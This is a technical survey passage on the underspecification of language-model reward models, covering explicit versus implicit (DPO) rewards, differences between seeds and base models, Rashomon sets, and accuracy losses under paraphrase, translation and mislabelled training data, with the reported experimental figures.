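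Early in training, pairs whose representations are far apart have the most influence. The size of the gradient for the head is the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two representations. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar bound for the layers below and confirms the pattern in real reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with distance. On the benchmark RewardBench, reasoning pairs, which may differ by one logical mistake, had the closest representations and the weakest updates. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much further apart.

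Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average. The change consistently improved reward models across two language models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each, with gains of over 5% on reasoning. With a fixed representation, weights like these would not change the maximum-margin limit, because the growing gaps eventually outweigh any constant factor. The gains therefore suggest that ordinary reward model training stops well short of that limit.

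The stopping rule also affects which model a developer gets. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), its validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at the end, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The classifier made fewer mistakes, but its confidence in the remaining ones was higher. Stopping at the lowest loss would have selected a different model than stopping at the highest accuracy.

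### Explicit and implicit reward models

Two reward models can share the same data, loss and language model and still differ in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model applies a linear head to the hidden representation. An implicit reward model uses the language model's own probabilities:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This formula comes from taking the equation for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solving it for the reward. The solution has one more term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Rafailov and colleagues used this result in 2023 to develop direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Every language model trained this way can also score responses.

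Implicit reward models tend to rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, a DPO model with 8 billion parameters ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while four explicit models of similar size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward formula.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models in a controlled setting and analyses how one training step affects other responses. For an explicit model with a fixed representation, the update formula is the one already given for the scalar head. It depends on a response's words only through the response's hidden representation, so the step also raises the reward of a paraphrase whose representation is close to that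 of the preferred response.

In an implicit reward model with a fixed representation, training adjusts the matrix that converts representations into token scores. The change in reward is then a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term is the similarity between the hidden representations of the text before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical, but often negative if they are different and each would be likely in the other's place, as synonyms are. Training on a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of a response that means the same thing.

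For instance, suppose a language model answers a question with "yes" 40% of the time and with "sure", "no" and "never" 20% of the time each, and an annotator prefers "yes" to "no". A small training step raises the score of "yes" by one unit, lowers that of "no" by one unit and leaves the other two unchanged. But the probabilities must add up to one, so every log probability also falls by the average change in score, which is $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ units. The reward of "yes" therefore rises by 0.8 units and that of "no" falls by 1.2. The rewards of "sure" and "never" both fall by 0.2, so the model has learned nothing about which of them is better.

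#### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues formalize this observation in a theorem, which assumes that the representations are fixed, every response in the training data is a single token, both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small. Both models then reach perfect training accuracy. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit model is exactly 50% accurate at every training step, because it gives the two tokens equal rewards. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the maximum-margin separator does.

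The negative half of the theorem holds for any representation, because the matrix has one row per token and the gradient for a row is zero if its token is not among the training responses. The difference in reward between two such tokens therefore stays at zero. The positive half depends entirely on the representation. In the example with $k=2$, the maximum-margin separator ranks the long, wrong response above the short, correct one, so the theorem would give no guarantee for that pair.

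Realistic responses have many tokens, most of which also appear somewhere in the training data. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training. The weakness therefore concerns new wording in the responses.

### Paraphrases and new domains

In a first experiment, Razin and colleagues used statements from a personality dataset and asked whether the language model agreed. The chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". They trained explicit and implicit reward models from each of four small language models, with three random seeds, adjusting all the parameters. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, on both the training statements and new ones. On reworded responses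 such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were 2.2% accurate on the training statements and 1.9% on new ones.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned to rank the reworded pairs backwards. Part of the reason may be that both reworded agreements begin with "My", as do half of the disagreements in the training data but none of the agreements. Relying on individual tokens in this way would match the theory's prediction, but it also means that the 2% figure may depend on the few phrases in the test.

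The second experiment used ordinary preference data and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, again with three seeds each. Razin and colleagues trained one set of reward models on 2,000 chat comparisons from the dataset UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 comparisons of math solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, 39 kept the original meaning.

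| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models were better on chat and reworded chat, but they also lost almost nine percentage points of accuracy when the wording changed. On paraphrases alone, the explicit model was more accurate in all 18 pairings of language model and seed.

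Implicit models did as well as explicit models or better when the subject changed. After training on chat, implicit models scored 73.7% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 83.0% on its code pairs, while explicit models scored 51.3% and 75.4%. The two kinds scored equally on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, implicit models scored 74.0% on code and explicit models 60.4%, but both kinds scored below 50% on ordinary chat. The last average in the table therefore combines one useful result with several at or below chance.

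The results for RewardBench's mathematics pairs are particularly odd. Implicit models did much better on these pairs after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on mathematics (51.5%), while explicit models did better after training on mathematics. Sensitivity to tokens could explain why mathematical training failed to transfer, but not why training on chat helped so much. Razin and colleagues leave for future work the cases where implicit models do better.

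The experiments also included generative reward models, which prompt a language model to judge whether a response is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward depends on the response mainly through its hidden representation, and the results resembled those of the explicit models. After training on chat, the generative models scored 66.6% on reworded chat and 61.6% on mathematics and code.

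### Generation and verification

Other researchers had suggested a different reason for the gap. Raising the implicit reward of a response also raises its probability, so an implicit model might have to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. In many tasks, producing an answer is much harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can check answers without learning to produce them. Multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives a model whose implicit reward is exactly $\delta$ higher for each correct response than for each incorrect one. With $\delta = \beta$, the factor is about 2.7. A model that answered correctly once in a million attempts would then do so at most about 2.7 times in a million, yet its implicit reward would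 rank every correct response above every incorrect one.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large graph. They trained a language model with a billion parameters on 1,000 ten-vertex graphs, each paired with a valid route and an invalid one. On new graphs, the implicit model recognised the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When asked to produce a route for each graph, the implicit model produced no valid routes.

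The need to generate text therefore cannot be a general explanation for why implicit reward models are less accurate. It could still matter when comparing language models trained with DPO to those trained with reinforcement learning.

Razin and colleagues also examined two other differences between the formulas, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. An implicit reward depends on the representations at every token and subtracts the reference model's log probability, whereas an explicit reward normally uses only the last token's representation. The pattern of results stayed much the same when they averaged the representations of all tokens in the explicit model or removed the reference from the implicit one.

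### Training the layers below the head

Most reward model training also changes the hidden representation, which the theorems hold fixed. In the correctness-and-length example, gradient descent could adjust the scales of the two features together with their weights, starting from scales of 1 and $k$ and weights of zero. Both features receive the same error signal, so both scales grow by the same factor, and the reward gap still divides between correctness and length in the ratio $1:k^2$. Pairs that differ in only one feature would change the scales unequally, and a real network can also build new features or merge old ones.

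Razin and colleagues note that a changing representation adds terms to both update formulas, and that these terms depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. In their experiments with natural-language responses, they trained every parameter and still found the weakness on new wording, so the extra terms did not cancel the effect. The formulas do not predict how large the effect will be for long responses or how a model will behave in a new domain.

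The maximum-margin theorem also applies to deep networks only in restricted cases. Soudry and colleagues extend it to networks in which training adjusts a single layer and, after some point, the same hidden units stay active for each example. For networks that train all their layers, later work found similar limits in some special cases, but those limits minimise the size of the parameters, and many parameter settings of a nonlinear network can tie for the minimum. A developer has no formula like $(1,k)/(1+k^2)$ for predicting which reward a full training run will select.

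## Equally accurate models that disagree: experiments with seeds and base models

Developers can measure how much the outcome of training varies by retraining a model and comparing equally accurate copies on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues did this for image classifiers, medical models and language models, usually changing only the random seed. They call the comparison a stress test. It may use a new kind of data, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera. It may also measure accuracy separately for different groups of people, or change one word of a sentence to see whether the output changes. To judge whether a pipeline was underspecified, they compared how much results varied on the stress test and on ordinary test data. They also checked whether ordinary accuracy predicted performance on the stress test, and whether chance alone could explain the differences between copies.

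### An epidemic and a random network

The problem can arise without a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model in which infected people pass on a disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately, just as the comparisons of correct, long responses with wrong, short ones determined only $a+b$.

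Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.3 per day. The values $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$ fit this rate as well as $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$. The first pair predicts that about 3% of the population has the disease at the peak, and the second predicts about 58%. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the pair that gradient descent returned depended on its starting value of $D$.

Their theoretical example is closer to a reward model. A network with one hidden layer computes

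$$f(x) = \theta^{\top}\phi(Wx),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The first-layer weights $W$ keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only $\theta$, much as it might adjust only the scalar head of a reward model. If there are more hidden units than training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one.

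D'Amour and colleagues analyse what happens as the network, the dataset and the number of input coordinates all grow in fixed proportion. Two copies with different random $W$ then have the same error on ordinary inputs, but the functions they compute differ almost as much as that error allows. For either copy, adding a particular small vector to every test input roughly triples its error while barely affecting the other copy. Each copy therefore has a weakness that ordinary testing doesn't reveal, in a direction that depends on its $W$. But the vector is a worst case chosen for that copy, so the result doesn't show how often real distribution shifts would do similar damage.

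### Vision, medicine and language

To test the effect of realistic shifts, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single checkpoint pretrained on a much bigger image collection. One stress test used distorted versions of the ImageNet test images, and another, ObjectNet, used images of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

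| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about twenty times as much between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test. Its accuracy varied less between copies on pixelated images, but more when the contrast changed. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on distorted ones.

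The copies had similar accuracy on ObjectNet but often gave different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ordinary images from the same categories. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because classifiers that are usually wrong can disagree by giving different wrong labels.

The medical results are weaker. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. A statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images did not explain this ($p = 0.007$). Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types, but not for the new one. Among ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, accuracy on one of four skin types varied more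 than chance would suggest ($p = 0.03$). With four tests, one such result is not strong evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues describe it as exploratory.

For language, they pretrained the model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on several tasks. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were. The ratings from all 100 copies correlated strongly with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. In the stress test, the models compared whether "a doctor is walking" was closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's answers and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

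In a second task, the model had to identify the person a pronoun referred to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Copies with the same pretraining seed tended to rely on gender to a similar degree. The more accurate copies relied on gender about as much as the others, so the stereotype was a spurious feature that the task did not require.

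A third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had many stress tests. Ordinary accuracy varied by about one percentage point, and results on one stress test were usually a poor predictor of results on another. Choosing the seed that does best on one known weakness is therefore unlikely to help with the rest.

### The same answer for different reasons

Changing the seed samples only a few of the models that fit the data, and ordinary training may rarely reach some of the others. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, search for them deliberately. They train several models together and add a penalty for relying on the same features. The penalty uses each model's input gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. For models $f_1$ and $f_2$, it is

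$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

which is 1 if the two gradients point along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In the correctness-and-length example, the model that rewards only correctness has the gradient (4, 0), and the model that rewards only length has the gradient (0, 4). These gradients are perpendicular, so the penalty for this pair is zero. A model that weights both features equally has the gradient (2, 2), and pairing it with either of the other models gives a penalty of 0.5.

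With images, the penalty alone would be too easy to satisfy. An image has so many pixels that two models' gradients can differ only in directions in which natural images don't vary, so the models give the same answer to every natural image. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second term that keeps the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary.

Using this method, they trained three models to answer questions about pictures. The models gave identical answers on most training and validation data, but heat maps showed that they used different parts of the images. The experiment shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because the penalty made the models differ.

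#### Rashomon sets

A Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose loss is within a small margin of the best. The name goes back to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman about models that fit the same data equally well but lead to different explanations of it. In the correctness-and-length example, with a margin of 0.001, the Rashomon set contains every model for which $a+b$ is between about 3.7 and 4.4, whatever the difference between $a$ and $b$. It includes models that score short responses much higher than long ones, because the training pairs place no limit on that difference.

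The definition concerns only the training distribution, so members of a Rashomon set may agree or disagree on new inputs, and even a large set may contain models that behave similarly. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested this on small image and tabular datasets in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks at a time, varying only the initial weights, the order of the examples or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

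Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within the margin but produced more disagreement among them. Apicella and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of inputs on which at least two networks in a set gave different answers. Adding networks to a set cannot lower that share, so the smaller sets' size does not explain their greater disagreement. These experiments did not involve distribution shift or reward models, but they suggest that the number of good solutions is a poor guide to how much their outputs differ.

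### How much of the variation is sampling noise?

Differences between seeds can also look more important than they are. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of a small network on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best copy beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of copies that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely luck.

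The copies' errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the copies classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 22.0% of the copies would get both right, and 21.8% did. A copy's test accuracy is therefore like the average of 10,000 flips of differently weighted coins, so it varies from one copy to the next even if all the copies would be equally accurate on an unlimited supply of images.

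Jordan estimates the real variation by subtracting the part that independent errors would produce:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of test examples and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of copies that get example $i$ wrong. The measured standard deviation was 0.15 points, but the estimate for unlimited data was only 0.03.

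The same arithmetic applies to reward models. Suppose reward models from different seeds disagree about 20% of preference pairs on average, and their errors are independent. Even if all the models were equally accurate over the whole distribution of pairs, their accuracies on a test set of 1,000 pairs would have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A developer who trains ten reward models and keeps the one with the best validation score may therefore gain almost no accuracy.

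However, Jordan found much more real variation under distribution shift. Among 1,000 copies of an ImageNet classifier, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set and 0.257 points on a test set of sketches. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern. The accuracies of their ResNet-50 copies varied no more than expected by chance on ordinary ImageNet images ($p = 0.20$), but more than that on ObjectNet ($p = 0.002$). A quarter of a point is still small, but the 2.4 points on pixelated images show how much the effect depends on the type of shift.

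The other exception was unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Reward model training is also fine-tuning, so developers can't assume all their seeds are equally good, even on familiar data.

Two equally accurate copies of a model make different mistakes if their errors are independent, so equal average accuracy does not make them interchangeable. The difference matters little for an average over many images, but in best-of-n selection a single error can change the output.

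### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this directly. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch with five different seeds at each of three sizes. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size. The three tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging a helpful assistant's replies, and judging whether a summary was factual. The factuality task used labels for single responses instead of comparisons.

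For the two tasks with comparisons, the table shows accuracy on held-out pairs (with standard deviation) and how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16.

| Task | Parameters | Accuracy | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65% | 39% |
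| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 55% | 44% |

The accuracies were close, with standard deviations below one point here and at most 1.2 points in the factuality task. But reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time. They still agreed much more often than random picks would, which match about 6% of the time.

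Agreement between models did not increase with model size. It stayed at about 40–45% for models with different pretraining seeds, and it fell with each increase in size for models with the same pretraining seed. In the larger models, changing only the fine-tuning seed changed the choice in almost half of all cases.

Different picks would matter less if the top responses were almost equally good, and the scores suggest that they often were. With the 3-billion-parameter summary models, the average reward was 0.67 for a single random response and 2.45 for the best of 16, as scored by the model that chose it. Models with a different pretraining seed gave the same chosen responses an average of 2.02, so the improvement was about three quarters as large by their scores. It was about 90% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed.

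Any noisy scoring method would produce part of the shortfall, since selection favours scores that are high by mistake. The effect is still a practical problem because it grows with the number of candidates. The absolute gap between the choosing model's score and the score from models with other pretraining seeds rose from 0.43 with 16 candidates to 0.53 with 64. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues conclude that even best-of-n selection promotes responses on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

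#### Disagreement during reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked how well reward models agreed as reinforcement learning changed the language model. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries for each prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds.

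Underspecification predicts this fall, because training moves the summaries away from those that annotators compared. Part of the fall may also have a simpler cause, since reinforcement learning often makes a language model's outputs more alike, and similar summaries are harder to rank consistently. Larger errors and smaller differences in quality can both lower a rank correlation, so the correlation alone can't distinguish them.

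Each pretraining seed set the initial weights and also selected a different sample of text from the same source, because none of the T5 models went through the whole pretraining dataset. The experiment varied both together, so it does not show which matters more.

These measurements date from 2023, and the largest reward models had 3 billion parameters; some later open ones are nine times as large. Repeating the experiment at a larger scale would require pretraining several large language models that differ only in their seeds, which is expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models for others to study. They also made use of the disagreement by combining the scores of several reward models.

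### Reward models built from different language models

Few developers pretrain a language model just to turn it into a reward model. Most download one, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how the choice of base model affects the reward.

Their method builds on exhaustive token search, which they had introduced a year earlier. A reward model is given a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token in its vocabulary as a response. This ranks all possible one-token answers without sampling responses from a language model. In the earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored variations of "Freedom".

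To test whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues compared ten leading open reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 versions of the prompt and, to save computation, scored only nouns from a dictionary compiled by psychologists, which marks words related to agency, such as "success" and "skills", and to communion, such as "love" and "friends".

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is moderate, and both groups ranked communion words high. On average, the top ten words for Gemma-based models included five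 communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Half of the prompts asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest, and on those prompts the pattern reversed. This rules out the explanation that each group gives certain words high scores whatever the question. But words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between the groups for both kinds of prompt, so those results may partly reflect a general preference for certain words.

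The comparison of published models has other weaknesses. Three developers made eight of the ten models. Size was also confounded with the base model, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion.

#### Tracing the difference to the language models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the language models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to the dictionary's nouns. They found the same pattern both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the versions that had only been pretrained, so instruction training can't be the only source.

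They also treated the difference between the two language models as an implicit reward. By the formula behind DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between Llama's probability $q$ and Gemma's probability $p$ is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. Used directly, this ratio gives extreme values to meaningless tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average of the two probabilities:

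$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

A token then gets a large score only if at least one model is reasonably likely to produce it. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with Llama sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the ten published reward models.

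#### Training on identical data

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They trained the models in pairs, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. One pair used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and four other pairs used between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset. Here they scored the full vocabulary every 1,000 training steps.

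In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. The Llama-based model moved towards communion words and the Gemma-based one towards agency words, so training on the comparisons brought the models closer together without making them agree. Across the runs, the source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to make the gap small.

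This figure does not hold for other language models. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other two had not closed after 106,000 comparisons. In the Skywork run, the gap did not narrow at all. Published Llama and Gemma reward models also differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their developers had used a regulariser that may help preserve the original language model.

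The training method may have contributed too. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to the network's weight matrices instead of changing every weight freely. Full training might change the starting representation more and need fewer comparisons, but they did not test this.

These results don't show that any of the reward models is wrong. People disagree about whether love or freedom is greater, and ordinary preference datasets probably contain few comparisons about this. The reward model still has to score both answers, and its scores then depend largely on the language model it started from. The maximum-margin formula predicts the same dependence for a fixed representation.

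### What seeds and base models each reveal

When only the fine-tuning seed changes, the data, architecture and starting representation all stay the same, so any real difference in behaviour is underspecification in the strict sense. Changing the pretraining seed also changes the starting representation, though the training recipe is the same. Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, architecture, vocabulary and later training, so comparing them shows that the starting point matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

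The seed experiments give a developer an idea of how much two reward models will disagree, but not in which direction. The difference between Llama and Gemma has a consistent direction across versions and sizes, so a developer can anticipate it when choosing a base model. However, Christian and colleagues fixed the seeds in their training runs, so those runs do not show how large this difference is compared with the variation between seeds. Training reward models with several seeds from each base model would measure this.

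A test that changes only the seed can miss a preference that every copy inherits. Suppose one language model stores correctness at scale 1 and length at a scale $k$ that varies between 1.8 and 2.2 depending on the pretraining seed. After training on the comparisons that don't separate length from correctness, every copy would score a long, wrong response above a short, correct one. Their agreement might look like evidence that the annotators wanted long responses. A different language model with $k = 0.5$ would score the short, correct response higher after training on the same comparisons.

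## Reward model errors on new inputs and under optimisation

Retraining with different seeds or base models shows how much reward models disagree, but how much harm this does depends on the inputs they receive in use. Users may ask about subjects that no annotator saw, a newer language model may write the responses, or a familiar answer may be worded differently. The reward model's scores don't cause these shifts, but they do cause the shift that occurs when developers train a policy against the reward model.

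### New prompts and new responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measures shifts in prompts and in responses separately. It tests a small open reward model on English summaries, then on versions with the prompts, the summaries or both translated into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and its accuracy.

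| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by two percentage points, and translating the responses lowered it by almost seven. A likely reason is that the two responses being compared share a prompt, so a reward model can often rank them without using the prompt much. Even random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected.

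They also changed random words in the responses, at rates from slight to extreme. Confidence fell more slowly than accuracy at first and caught up only when the text was badly scrambled, so the model was most overconfident about responses that were slightly unusual. All these figures come from one model, and translation may have blurred some real differences in quality.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar inputs by computing $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$ from the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ for a pair of responses. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated responses, this measure identified the translated pair 73% of the time. But adding a constant $C(x)$ to both rewards for a prompt $x$ changes the measure by $-C(x)$, and comparisons between the responses can't determine that constant because it leaves the difference between their rewards unchanged. The method may therefore work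 for one reward model and fail for another that fits the data equally well.

#### Who wrote the response

A reward model can also learn to recognise the source of a response. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained billion-parameter reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets, PRISM and Community. Each comparison appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five, so they could measure how much the probability of the annotator's choice rose when the comparison was in the training data.

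In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, and which model wrote a response strongly affected the results. The reward models favoured the style of certain language models, and were usually correct because people favoured those models too. When people preferred the other response, the reward models did badly unless they had trained on that exact comparison. The same happened with response length and compliance with the request. This resembles what happened with Puli and colleagues' synthetic data, where a classifier used a shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions.

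In Community, all the responses in a comparison came from the same language model, but the reward models' accuracy depended on how users were recruited. The dataset's developers had recruited a second wave of users to include more people without higher education. The reward models predicted these users' choices poorly unless their training data included choices from this wave.

The features Verhoeven and colleagues examined explained 33% to 63% of the variation in performance and memorisation. These are correlations, and the estimates are noisy because each comparison had only five held-out runs. Still, a preference for one writer's style does little to help a reward model choose between two responses when a new language model wrote both.

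#### Wrong labels on one subject

Labelling errors can cause a reward model to make mistakes on subjects that are not in the training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* fine-tuned leading open reward models on 1,000 comparisons whose labels favoured harmful advice, either all medical or all financial, and then tested the models on eight subjects. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful response. On the other seven subjects, it preferred the harmful response in 86% of pairs after the medical training and 97% after the financial training.

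On eight general questions, the effect was weaker and less consistent. The medical version chose the harmful response in 17% of pairs and the financial version in 37%. The financial version's share ranged from 90% for a question about a husband to 3% for one about historical figures. Both versions lost only about five points on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, so a developer who checked just the overall score could easily have missed the change.

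The 1,000 medical comparisons fit a reward for harmful medical advice and a reward for harmful advice in general equally well, and training produced a reward closer to the general one. However, part of the change was unrelated to harm. A control model trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers chose harmful advice in about 10% of pairs, and the average margin by which sound advice outscored harmful advice fell from 37 points to 3.

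### New wording

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed pairs from the benchmark RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. They tested ten of the benchmark's top reward models, and all lost accuracy. In the mathematics pairs, format was a spurious sign of correctness, because the correct solution always gave its answer in a box and the wrong solution always gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

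The changes also altered how the models ranked by accuracy. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own, for which they report paraphrases separately.

| Category | Original accuracy | Drop after paraphrasing | Average drop after other changes |
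|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

Many of the other changes are artificial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of code, so the paraphrase column is a better guide to ordinary use. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have altered the meaning. The drops in accuracy are also smaller than the share of rankings that changed, because some pairs go from wrong to right. If 12% of rankings become wrong and 7% become right, accuracy falls by only 5 points.

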